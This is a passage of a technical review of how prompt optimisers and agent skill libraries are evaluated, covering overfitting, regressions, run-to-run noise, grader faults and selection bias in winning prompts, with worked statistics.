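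Fu and colleagues' method, TextReg, discards feedback that concerns only one example and checks each rewrite for added length and narrower rules. Its prompts ended at 160 tokens and scored 47.0% on the seven-object puzzles, but they scored about two points lower than TextGrad's on the original three-object puzzles. An acceptance gate that tested only three-object puzzles would have selected the TextGrad prompts, which did worse on the harder ones.

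### Long optimisation without classical overfitting

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, seem to find the opposite. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet optimise a prompt for 100 steps, going through a set of only 30 training examples ten times. They repeated this five times on each of three benchmarks: expert science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators.

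In classical overfitting, accuracy on the training examples keeps rising while accuracy on new ones stalls or falls. Melcer and colleagues instead found that training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after one. When they supplied consistently wrong answers as the training labels, the optimised prompts didn't lead the model to reproduce them.

The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because Melcer and colleagues tested on new questions from the same benchmarks, while Fu and colleagues tested on harder or different tasks. Fu and colleagues say that a prompt may keep doing well on new examples of its original task while getting worse on harder variants.

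Fu and colleagues argue that prompts fill up with rules from particular examples, but Melcer and colleagues think that the edits mostly improve general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely use an insight from any one question. The choice of model may explain the disagreement. Qwen3-8B's edits to the GSM8K prompt are full of details from single problems, including a reminder that 250 + 375 + 320 is 945 and not 940.

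A false rule raised test accuracy in Melcer and colleagues' experiments with liar puzzles. "Unknown" is occasionally the right answer to these puzzles, but the model gives it far too often. A model acting as critic wrongly stated that one puzzle had a definite solution, and the proposer turned this into a rule that such puzzles always have one. The rule helped because the test came from the same benchmark, where "unknown" is rarely correct. It would probably lower accuracy on a set with more undecidable puzzles.

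*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger loss without any change of task. After GEPA tuned a prompt on 30 arithmetic problems, accuracy on 50 new ones fell from 62.4% to 34.0%. Singh attributes the drop to the prompt fitting the training problems too narrowly. This is weak evidence against Melcer and colleagues, because Singh used a reimplementation of GEPA and the test was small. Another passage in the paper gives the starting accuracy as about 33%, which would mean there was no loss.

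### Revisions to real skills

These experiments use benchmark tasks and optimisers that run for a few dozen steps. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how people and agents revise skills in practice. It reconstructs the histories of 3,159 skills from 856 public code repositories. Of the 6,957 saved revisions, 37.6% were signed by an AI agent or bot, about the same share as for other changes in those repositories. Models may have written some of the unsigned revisions too. The results therefore describe a mixture of human and machine edits.

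Wang and colleagues compared the first and last versions of each skill and picked out new rules that named something checkable, such as a command or a file path. For each rule, a model wrote a user request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. Other models answered the request with the old or the new version in the prompt, and a program checked whether the command or path appeared in the answer. For example, one revision to a note-organising skill added a project index that the agent must read. Sixteen models named the index in none of 80 attempts with the old version and in 43 of 80 with the new one.

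Across 300 such rules, the new version raised compliance by 41 percentage points on average, with gains of 34 to 45 points for individual models. Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained 42 to 45 points on a smaller set. The gain was 51 to 66 points when the old skill had never mentioned the command or path, but averaged only 8 points when it had. This fits the evidence from repeated rewriting that a skill helps most by supplying what the model doesn't know.

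These rules helped every model by a similar amount, unlike the field-order fix. That makes sense, because no model can guess the path of a project's index file, whereas the effect of an output format depends on how each model reasons. But Wang and colleagues could only study rules that a simple text check can grade, which excluded many prohibitions and conditional rules. Those may transfer less well.

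A model can also pass the check by repeating a path it has just read, so tests with working agents are more informative. Wang and colleagues gave four agents 80 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the repository where they could run commands. Adding the new skill to the prompt raised the rate at which agents took the required action by an average of 23 points. Judges assessed the work of three of the agents without knowing which version each had used, and the share of correct results rose by 10 points.

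All of these tasks needed the new rule. In a sample of later changes to the parts of a project that a rule covered, Wang and colleagues estimate that only 25% needed the rule, so the benefit in everyday work is probably much smaller.

### Skills that load on demand

In the first round of sandbox tests, the prompt contained the whole skill. Wang and colleagues then let the agents decide whether to open the skill's body, as in ordinary use, and the average gain in required actions fell from 23 to 12 points. The agents kept about 51% of the original gain (95% confidence interval 28 to 75%). The three open models kept about 38%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points either way.

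To benefit from a new rule, an agent has to open the skill, see the rule and then follow it. Wang and colleagues traced these steps for two of the agents:

| Runs with the new version (%) | Qwen 3.5-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the skill | 89 | 88 |
| Rule appeared when the agent read the skill | 71 | 69 |
| Agent took the required action once the rule appeared | 61 | 88 |

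Multiplying the first two rows suggests that both agents saw the rule in only a little over 60% of runs. In most of the other runs, an agent missed the rule because the sandbox showed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a command's output. A harness that displays whole files would probably preserve more of the gain.

Qwen followed the rule about as often after opening the file (61%) as when the whole skill was in the prompt (62%). Its smaller gain therefore seems to come from not reading the rule, rather than from reading it and ignoring it. Sonnet missed the rule about as often as Qwen, so its unchanged gain is harder to explain. Sonnet was run only once per task, so that result may be partly chance.

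A developer who tests an edit by pasting the whole skill into the prompt can therefore overestimate how much the edit will help. In this sandbox, an agent could open a long skill file and still not see a new rule in the middle of it.

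## Tasks that break while the average rises

An agent can follow a new skill and fail a task it used to solve. Tank and Nama counted how often this happened when they gave skills to agents that had none.

### Eighteen comparisons

The tasks came from two office benchmarks. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins spanning almost a century. Tank and Nama selected 94 hard questions and accepted numerical answers within about 1% of the correct value. They also used 392 spreadsheet-editing tasks from SpreadsheetBench.

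Three agents attempted all 486 tasks: MiniMax-M2.7 in the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent first worked without skills. An analysis step then extracted recurring errors from its traces, and three skill-writing tools each turned the same list of errors into a library of skills. One tool followed Anthropic's guide and another followed OpenAI's. The third, which Tank and Nama wrote, checks its own drafts against a checklist and updates an existing skill where it can. The libraries were very different. For MiniMax-M2.7, the OpenAI-guide tool wrote 23 skills and Tank and Nama's wrote seven.

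Each agent then ran every task again with each library. Three agents, four conditions and 486 tasks make 5,832 runs and eighteen comparisons between a library and no skills. The table shows gains, then regressions:

| Benchmark and agent | Pass rate without skills (%) | Anthropic-guide library | OpenAI-guide library | Self-critique library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, OpenCode | 51.1 | 14 / 13 | 16 / 12 | 15 / 6 |
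| OfficeQA Pro, Codex | 54.3 | 17 / 15 | 11 / 9 | 16 / 13 |
| OfficeQA Pro, Claude Code | 72.3 | 10 / 2 | 12 / 7 | 11 / 4 |
| SpreadsheetBench, OpenCode | 63.3 | 62 / 35 | 45 / 41 | 48 / 39 |
| SpreadsheetBench, Codex | 65.8 | 30 / 23 | 30 / 27 | 28 / 23 |
| SpreadsheetBench, Claude Code | 70.2 | 59 / 16 | 63 / 20 | 66 / 19 |

All eighteen pass rates rose, but every library had regressions. In total there were 553 gains and 324 regressions, so the regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. The same task can break under all three libraries and be counted each time, so fewer than 324 different tasks broke. The gains may be larger than they would be on new tasks, because the tools wrote the skills from failures on the same benchmark questions.

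Counting regressions as well as fixes can reverse the ranking of the libraries. With Claude Code on OfficeQA Pro, the OpenAI-guide library fixed 12 tasks and broke 7, the self-critique library fixed 11 and broke 4, and the Anthropic-guide library fixed 10 and broke 2. The net gains were 5, 7 and 8 tasks, so the library that fixed the fewest tasks had the highest pass rate.

Ranking the libraries by pass rate would put them in the right order, but it wouldn't show that one broke seven working tasks and another broke two. The difference in this example, three tasks out of 94, is also too small to establish that one library is better than another. On SpreadsheetBench, the leading libraries won mainly because they gained more tasks.

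Large changes can also occur while the average hardly moves. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, access to skills raised the average share of checks that agents passed from 76.59% to 76.93%. But in 240 pairs of runs (6.1% of the total), the shares with and without the skill differed by at least half.

### Testing ten gains against two regressions

Tank and Nama used the exact McNemar test to judge whether a library had changed the pass rate. The test counts only the tasks whose result differed between the two runs. If the skills make no difference, each of these tasks is equally likely to be a gain or a regression.

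With 10 gains and 2 regressions there are twelve tosses. Zero regressions can happen in one way, one regression in 12 ways and two regressions in 66 ways, out of 2¹² equally likely sequences. The probability of two or fewer is

(1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 ≈ 0.019

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives p = 0.039. The other two libraries in the same row of the table have p = 0.118 (11 gains, 4 regressions) and p = 0.359 (12 gains, 7 regressions).

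A p-value below 0.05 is often taken as evidence of a real effect, and five of the eighteen comparisons have one. But if none of the libraries had any effect, about one of the eighteen tests would still fall below 0.05 by chance. Tank and Nama therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.05 / 18 ≈ 0.0028. The 10-to-2 result is well above this threshold, and OpenCode's result of 62 gains and 35 regressions is also above it, at p = 0.008. Only the three SpreadsheetBench results with Claude Code are below it.

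The other fifteen libraries may still have had an effect. Bonferroni is a strict correction, and it would be surprising for all eighteen pass rates to rise if skills did nothing. But the rises are weaker evidence than eighteen independent results would be, because the three comparisons for each agent and benchmark share the same run without skills. If that run scored low by chance, all three libraries would look better than they are.

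A high p-value also doesn't mean that a library broke nothing. OpenCode's 45 gains and 41 regressions on SpreadsheetBench give p = 0.747, and they would give the same value even if all 41 regressions were real. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, explains that the test compares the average pass rate in the two conditions. It doesn't measure how many tasks became less likely to pass.

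### A description that the agent never follows up

Tank and Nama then tried to find out why tasks broke. One of them compared the traces for all 81 regressions on OfficeQA Pro and assigned each a cause.

Tank and Nama attribute 14 regressions to what they call skill-description osmosis, in which a skill's description changes the agent's behaviour even though the agent never opens the skill. Their main example is question UID0096, which asks for a moving average of the customs-duty rate around 1940. The correct answer is 37.7%. Claude Code answered 37.708% without skills and 38.757% with each of the three libraries. It opened no skill in any of these runs, so the libraries had added only their descriptions to its prompt. All three sets of descriptions contain the word "revised", which they think led the agent to use a revised figure.

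They argue that a chance error would not appear under three separately written libraries. But all three comparisons use the same run without skills, which weakens the argument. If Claude Code answers this question correctly one time in four, whatever its prompt contains, the probability that it passes without skills and fails with all three libraries is 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 0.105. A benchmark with ten such questions would produce about one case like UID0096 by chance.

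The identical wrong answers don't rule this out either. As *OfficeQA Pro* notes, later bulletins often revise earlier statistics, so the same year may have two plausible figures. An agent that picks the wrong one would get the same wrong answer each time. Running the question several more times without skills would show whether 37.708% was the agent's usual answer or a lucky one.

A second example has the same problem. The instruction in a spreadsheet task is to give "the number of the last day" in a list of dates, and the expected answer is 10, for 10 January. OpenCode wrote 10 without skills. With each library it wrote 45301, the number Excel stores for that date, again without opening a skill. One of the descriptions mentions integer formats for Excel numbers, which might have suggested this reading. But the instruction is ambiguous, and the same agent might well read it differently from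 run to run.

Descriptions may also help. OpenCode opened a skill on only 5 to 14% of the SpreadsheetBench tasks, and it opened none on 52 of the 62 tasks it newly solved with the Anthropic-guide library. Tank and Nama conclude that descriptions fix more tasks than they break. They may be right, but an agent that rarely opens skills will make most of its gains without opening one, whatever the cause, including chance.

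### A procedure that leads to the wrong figure

The most common label is grounding displacement, which applies to 59 of the 81 regressions. In these cases, the agent opens a skill and then reads the wrong table, year or definition on a question where it had previously found the right one.

Question UID0025 asks for the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and 1946, in millions of dollars. Without skills, OpenCode found 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With the Anthropic-guide library, it opened two skills about finding figures and doing arithmetic, used 949 and 407, and answered 542. The subtraction was right both times, and Tank and Nama conclude that the skill's procedure led the agent to use the wrong figure.

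However, the two figures for 1934 differ only in their first digit, so a misread digit could also explain the error. The pre-1996 bulletins are scans, and *OfficeQA Pro* warns that character recognition quality varies.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) gives a clearer case of a skill overriding the task. The task was to clean a table and fill in missing ages with the median. A model-written skill for cleaning data advised forward-fill, which copies the previous value in the column, whenever fewer than 30% of the values are missing. The model forward-filled the ages and failed. With a shorter version of the skill that left out this advice, it used the median and passed.

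The label applies even without such a match, as long as the agent opened a skill and made an error in choosing or reading the input. Codex opened a skill on 99 to 100% of the OfficeQA Pro questions, so almost any chance misreading there would count as grounding displacement. Of Codex's 37 regressions, 34 have this label.

Wrong inputs are also the usual cause of failure on this benchmark. Each agent failed between 13 and 24 questions both without skills and with all three libraries. Tank and Nama found that on these questions the agents had nearly always calculated a number from the wrong quantity. The answer to one question about Treasury debt in 1982 is 261, but every run gave a number near 67,200. So the high share of input errors among the regressions may reflect the questions more than the skills.

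### A missing check

The third proposed cause is verification displacement, in which a skill's procedure replaces a check the agent would otherwise have made of its answer. Question UID0100 asks for the average yearly growth of spending on the US courts, and for the slope and intercept of a line fitted to the logarithm of that spending. The correct values are 2.81, 0.030 and 8.706. Without skills, OpenCode's answer was within the tolerance. With the OpenAI-guide library, it got the line right but gave the growth as 2.87. With the Anthropic-guide library, it used a wrong growth figure and never produced a checked final answer.

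Tank and Nama label this a mixture of a wrong input and a missing check. Only three regressions have the mixed label, and none come from a missing check alone. They classify one case as a wrong input even though it looks like purely a missing check: the question asked for an absolute percentage change, and the agent answered −4.816 instead of 4.815. So there is very little evidence so far that skills suppress checks.

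The remaining five regressions on OfficeQA Pro have no clear cause. On SpreadsheetBench, Tank and Nama could only roughly sort the 243 regressions. They attribute 70 to descriptions, note that the agent had opened a skill in 46, and leave 95 unexplained. The other 32 were grader mistakes.

### Correct spreadsheets that the grader failed

SpreadsheetBench's grader uses a program called gnumeric to recalculate any formulas in the workbook, then compares the results with the expected values. Gnumeric can't evaluate some of Excel's newer functions and ways of referring to tables. If an agent uses one of these, the grader reads the cell as empty and marks the task as failed.

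In task 10452, the agent had to list only the entries that begin with "PK". Without skills, Codex used a helper column with INDEX and MATCH. With the Anthropic-guide library, it wrote a single AGGREGATE formula. Both workbooks were correct, but the grader read all nine cells of the AGGREGATE workbook as empty and recorded a regression.

Across the nine combinations of agent and library, 663 failed tasks had a formula in the graded cells. Tank and Nama recalculated them in a full spreadsheet program. The output was already correct in 226 cases and wrong in 396, and in the other 41 the program could not evaluate it either. Counting the 226 correct outputs as passes added 11 to 18 tasks per library for OpenCode and Claude Code, and 42 to 49 for Codex. With the OpenAI-guide library, Codex's pass rate rose from 66.6% to 79.1%.

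The corrected figures cover only the runs with skills, so they can't replace the ones in the table. Codex's uncorrected pass rate without skills was 65.8%, and the difference between that and the corrected 79.1% comes mostly from better grading rather than from the library. The grader must have marked some correct formulas wrong in the runs without skills too.

The fault also affects the three results that remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. A skill that leads the agent to write values instead of formulas can raise the score without making any workbook more correct, and SkillOpt added such a rule to its spreadsheet skill. Claude Code passed 43 more tasks with the Anthropic-guide library than without skills, and regrading added another 15. The improvement would disappear only if the grader had failed 58 correct outputs in the run without skills. No library had more than 49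 such outputs, so the improvement is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

In the 226 cases, the agents' outputs were correct and the grader needed fixing. Tank and Nama cite these cases as evidence that skills should tell agents to check their outputs, but the 396 formulas that gave wrong values support that advice better, since running them could have exposed the errors.

### Regressions between identical runs

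Tank and Nama ran each task only once in each condition, so some of the 324 regressions would have appeared by chance even if the skills had no effect.

Suppose that an agent passes each of 94 tasks with probability 0.9 and runs all of them twice. A false regression needs a pass on the first run and a fail on the second, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The expected number is

94 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 8.5

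There will also be about 8.5 false gains, so the two average scores will usually be close. The probability of seeing no regressions is 0.91⁹⁴, or about 1 in 7,000. Every library had at least one regression, which is what we would expect even if the libraries did no harm.

More generally, if task i passes with probability pᵢ, the expected number of false regressions is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the tasks. A task adds 0.25 if it passes half the time and nothing if it always passes or always fails. Claude Code's 2, 4 and 7 regressions on OfficeQA Pro are all below the example's 8.5, so its results were probably steadier. Chance could account for most or all of its regressions.

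*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) measured how often identical runs of coding agents disagree. On a set of hard tasks, the median disagreement rate was 13%. Changing the harness but keeping the same model also changed 13% of the outcomes, and changing the model changed 26%. On another set of tasks, identical runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash disagreed on 6 to 8% of tasks. The changes went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the pass rate.

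In Tank and Nama's eighteen comparisons, 877 of 4,374 outcomes changed, or 20%. If identical runs of their agents disagreed on 7 to 13% of tasks, and half of those disagreements were regressions, chance would produce roughly 150 to 280 of the 324 regressions. The 7 to 13% range comes from different tasks and models, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the skills could have caused far fewer regressions than the 324 counted. The surplus of 229 gains is harder to explain by chance, because chance gains and regressions balance on average.

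Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next token, doesn't remove the variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They ran every configuration ten times, and a configuration's best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation was no smaller at temperature zero, because small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request can still change a token.

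One changed token can be enough to make a task fail. In two runs of the same task at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues also show that an average pass rate reveals little about individual tasks. One agent passed 34.4% of the tasks on average. In five attempts, it would pass 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. It would therefore have mixed results on about 37% of the tasks, and any of these could appear to regress after a harmless edit.

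Other agents' outcomes may vary less between runs. *The Replay Gap* (2026) restarted agents partway through a task with either the same model or a different one. None of the 359 restarts with the same model changed the outcome. But these runs shared their early steps, which removes some of the variation, and even switching models changed only five outcomes. The rate of chance regressions therefore has to be measured for each agent and set of tasks.

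### Measuring the change that an edit caused

A no-change control, which is a second run of the same version on the same tasks, measures how much outcomes vary without an edit. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used one to study edits to a judge model's prompt. GPT-4.1 compared two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts and gave each prompt a win, a loss or a tie. Identical runs differed by about one point in the average score but disagreed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

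Yorke then edited the judge's instructions to put accuracy first. The average score moved by 0.49 points, while 26.9% of the outcomes changed. Identical runs disagreed on 21.2% of prompts with the old instructions and 19.3% with the new ones. Subtracting the average of these two rates from 26.9% leaves 6.7 percentage points that reruns don't explain. So the edit had a real effect that the average score barely reflected, but a rerun would have produced about three quarters of the changes anyway.

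The same subtraction works for tasks that an agent passes or fails. Suppose a task passes with probability p under the old version and q under the new one, and the runs are independent. The probability that the two versions disagree, minus the average probability that two runs of the same version disagree, is

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The average squared change in pass probability across tasks is zero only if no task's pass probability changed. It is positive if some tasks improved and others got worse, even when the average pass rate stays the same. A task that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 adds 0.09 to the sum before averaging, as does one that rises by the same amount. A positive average shows that the edit changed something, and the raw counts of gains and regressions give a rough idea of the direction.

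Each version needs its own control. In Yorke's experiment, identical runs disagreed 2.0 to 21.2% of the time, depending on the instructions. The control should also use the same model version, at about the same time, as the run it is compared with, because a company can update a hosted model between the two runs.

### Finding the tasks that got worse

Identifying individual regressions takes many more runs. Zhang gives an example in which both versions pass each task half the time, so no task has got worse. If each version is run three times, about 34% of tasks will still pass fewer times under the new version, by chance. Adding tasks makes that percentage more stable but doesn't bring it closer to the true figure of zero.

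Smaller drops take more runs to detect. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting that one task's pass probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, at the 0.05 significance level, requires about 29 runs of each version. Testing 94 tasks at once would require more. Detecting a change in the average takes fewer runs because the average pools all the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that their 500-task benchmark needs about nine runs per version to detect a change of 2 points, and 36 to detect a change of 1 point.

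Zhang suggests calculating a confidence interval for the change in each task's pass probability, rather than counting every task that looks worse. Evaluators can then report the share of tasks that they are confident got worse and the larger share that might have. Zhang found no study that reports either. Repeated runs can still reveal large losses without these intervals. When Guo and colleagues tested skills after thirty rewrites, the estimated share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 75.3% with the original skills to 63.2% with the rewritten ones.

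With only a few repeats, a skill's net effect can be too small to detect. Huang had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one skill for each of four kinds of data-science work, then tested nine model configurations on 56 tasks. Each configuration tried each task three times, and the majority result counted. The skills helped in 19 of the 504 task-configuration pairs and hurt in 23 (p = 0.644).

As a second control, to test the effect of a longer prompt that is no more relevant, Huang also tried skills of the same length about setting up office supplies. They helped in 14 combinations and hurt in 21 (p = 0.311). The test detected no advantage for the real skills over the irrelevant ones. Models answered in a single turn with the whole skill in the prompt, so the result may not hold for agents that open skills when they need them.

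Huang tried to repair the harm by adding a sentence that told the model to follow the task wherever it conflicted with the skill. This fixed 12 of the 23 combinations that the skill had broken. But it broke eight others that the models had passed both with and without the skill, mostly through formatting errors, and four that they had passed only with the skill. The pass rate rose from 67.5% to 68.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

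### No skills, descriptions only, full skills

Repeated runs can show that a skill library broke a task, but not whether the cause was a description or a body. To separate these, Tank and Nama propose comparing three conditions:

1. The agent has no skills.
2. The agent sees the descriptions but cannot open the skills.
3. The agent sees the descriptions and can open the skills.

The difference between the first two conditions shows the effect of the descriptions, and the difference between the last two shows what access to the bodies adds. Tank and Nama did not run the middle condition themselves, which is the main reason their evidence for osmosis remains uncertain.

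The three-way comparison avoids selection bias by including every task in every condition. A simpler method would compare only the runs in which the agent opened a skill with runs of the same tasks without skills, but Zhang shows how this can make useless skills appear to help. Suppose that skills have no effect and every run has a 50% chance of success, but the agent happens to open a skill only in the runs that succeed. Those runs have a 100% pass rate, against 50% without skills, so skills appear to add 50 points.

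The middle condition is practical to run. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a study of skills for medical agents, included one in which the agent could see the skills' descriptions but not their bodies or reference files. In the same study, the agents' accuracy at using skills was 88.51% after editing only the descriptions, 52.87% after editing only the bodies, and 96.55% after editing both. The descriptions mattered more on that measure, probably because an agent relies on them to decide which skill to open.

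A skill's description can also affect tasks that need a different skill. *SkillBrowser* (2026) kept the tasks, the model and the required skill the same and changed only the number of descriptions in the prompt. The agent loaded the skill it needed less often as the number of descriptions grew. Adding a skill can therefore cause a regression by making the agent less likely to load an old one, even if the new skill's instructions are correct.

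For an edit to an existing skill, the equivalent conditions are the old skill, the old body with the new description, and the new skill. Each condition needs repeated runs. UID0096 would be a good first test. If Claude Code usually answers 37.7% without skills and 38.8% with only the descriptions in its prompt, the descriptions caused the error. If it gives both answers about equally often in both conditions, the regression was due to chance.

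## Why the winning version's score is too high

When a developer tests a single edit, chance gains and chance regressions mostly cancel out, so the average score is about right. An editing loop scores many versions and keeps the highest scorer. That version may well be good, but chance probably raised its score too, so the score tends to overstate how it will do on new tasks. Statisticians call this error selection bias, or the winner's curse.

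### The highest of several noisy scores

Let μᵢ be the true pass rate of version i, meaning the share it would pass of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Its validation score is

Sᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ

where the error eᵢ comes from the limited number of tasks and from variation between runs. For any one version chosen in advance, the error averages to zero. The highest score is different. It is always at least as high as the score of the truly best version, so on average it is no lower than the best true pass rate. The winner's own true pass rate can't be higher than that. In symbols:

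E[max Sᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ ≥ E[μ of the winner]

If luck can put another version ahead of the truly best one, the first inequality is strict, so the winning score is too high on average.

Suppose that seven prompts all have a true pass rate of 70%, and the loop tests each on 24 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 24), or about 9.4 percentage points. The largest of seven independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.35 standard errors, so the expected bias is

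1.35 × 9.4 ≈ 13 points

(An exact calculation with whole numbers of passes gives 12.) The winner will score about 82% on average but pass 70% of new tasks. If one of the seven was the starting prompt, the developer will see an average gain of 12 or 13 points from edits that had no effect on the pass rate.

In practice all seven prompts run on the same 24 tasks, which reduces the bias. If those tasks happen to be hard, all seven scores fall together, which doesn't help any prompt beat the others. The bias comes only from the part of the error that differs between prompts. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 13 points to about 9.

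The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give its order of magnitude as σ√(2 ln H)/√M, where H is the number of candidates, M is the number of tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the score on a single task. By this formula, halving the bias takes four times as many tasks, while going from ten candidates to fifty increases it by only about 30%.

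They also simulated two systems whose prompts all had the same true accuracy, 59.6%, and tested them on 500 tasks. System B always tried three prompts, while system A tried between three and fifty:

| Prompts tried by system A | Excess in A's best score (points) | A's best score beats B's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94 |

If the errors had been independent, the winning score among fifty prompts would have been about 4.9 points too high. The simulated figure is lower, at least partly because the prompts were scored on the same tasks. Even so, system A nearly always looked better only because it had searched for longer.

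Picking the highest score can still be the right decision. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), an early study of prompt editing by language models, used no validation set by default, and its training accuracies were often 5 to 20% above its test accuracies. But in runs that did set aside validation data, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy, so training accuracy was a reasonable guide to which prompts were better even though it was too high.

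With very few tasks, the choice of a winner becomes unreliable. EvoSkill's 17 validation questions, for example, give a standard error of almost 12 points at an accuracy of 65%. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) adds that a small validation set makes it hard to tell whether a gap between validation and test scores comes from noise or from the method fitting its prompts to the validation examples.

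### A research agent and 24 validation tasks

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tried to separate these explanations. Their agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents and writing a report with citations. It has two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and writes, and one for a researcher that searches. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GEPA edited both prompts, using GPT-5.5 to propose the changes.

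Each report received a reward between 0 and 1. A wrong answer scored 0. Otherwise, the reward depended on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims, and whether the citations were numbered correctly. Language models judged relevance and support, which added noise to the scores.

GEPA had 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and scored seven candidates including the original, so the numbers match the worked example. Lumer and colleagues then ran the original and the winner on 500 held-out tasks:

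| Average reward | Original prompts | Winning prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (24 tasks) | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| Held-out test (500 tasks) | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The improvement on the test tasks was real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107, but the improvement measured on the validation set was about 2.6 times as large.

The reward rose on 287 of the 500 tasks, stayed the same on 66 and fell on 147. Some of the falls must be due to chance, since the agent and the judges vary between runs. Others plausibly happened because the new prompts tell the agent to put its answer first, and it sometimes committed to a wrong answer where it had hedged with the original prompts. On a subset of 200 tasks, 12 answers became correct and six became wrong, and each of those six could lose almost the whole reward.

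The winner's gain over the original prompts was 0.123 larger on the validation tasks than on the test tasks. The winner scored 0.093 higher on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, and the original prompts scored 0.030 lower. Judging by the spread of rewards in the test, an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.058, so the winner's excess of 0.093 is 1.6 standard errors. If seven candidates were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be expected to be 1.35 standard errors too high. Selection bias could therefore explain much of the winner's excess, but probably not all of it, because these candidates shared their tasks and were not equally good. The rest could be due to chance in how the tasks were split between the two sets.

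### An answer key that earned nothing

Memorisation is the obvious alternative explanation. GEPA's proposer reads the training examples, and it copied many of their answers into the prompts. The winning version had sections that paired training questions with their answers and source addresses. These sections made up 52% of the words in the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of those in the researcher's.

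Lumer and colleagues guarded against memorisation with a topic-disjoint split. They grouped the questions by source article and put each group entirely into the training, validation or test set. The 500 test questions covered 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets. Memorised training answers therefore couldn't help on the test set and couldn't help much on the validation set, so memorisation is an unlikely cause of the inflated validation score.

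They also tested the answer key directly, by running both versions on the 24 training questions. The reward rose by 0.090, close to the 0.079 on unfamiliar topics. The correctness score was 0.92 with either version, so the key did not help the agent get more answers right. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics in the key and 0.154 for the other topics. These are small samples with one run per question, but none of them suggests that the key raised the reward.

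It makes sense that the key didn't raise the training score much, since the agent could already find most of the answers by searching, and some entries in the key didn't match the benchmark's own answers. A similar key could raise the training score a lot for an agent that had no way to look things up.

The useful edits were general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key, kept these rules, and ran the shorter prompts on 100 held-out tasks. The shorter prompts scored 0.047 higher than the original, compared with 0.083 higher for the full version. The difference of 0.036 has a confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.096, so it is unclear whether removing the key lowered the score.

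### Three searches with different results

Lumer and colleagues repeated the whole search with different random seeds and tested each winner on the same 500 tasks:

| Search | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Gap | Held-out tasks that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 | 147 |
| Seed 1 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 | 113 |
| Seed 2 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 | 145 |

All three winners improved on the original, by 0.107 on average, which is good evidence that GEPA helped this agent. The largest gap was almost five times the smallest. Lumer and colleagues take this variation as a sign of noise, because they would expect memorisation to have a steadier effect. That argument is weaker than the direct test of the answer key, since each search produced different prompts and the amount of memorisation could have differed between them.

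The variation means a developer can't correct a validation gain by subtracting a standard amount. Seed 0 had a larger validation gain than seed 2 but a smaller held-out gain.

### What the proposer learns from a score

In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues changed the feedback that guided the search. Normally the proposer saw a separate assessment of each part of the reward, including the judges' reasons for marking down the weakest citations. They compared this with a coarser three-level reward, with three rounds of judging instead of one, and with a single number in place of the detailed feedback. Each version had two searches, and a common judge scored every final prompt on 120 held-out tasks:

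| Feedback during the search | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Detailed, three-level reward | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Detailed, judged three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| Single number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

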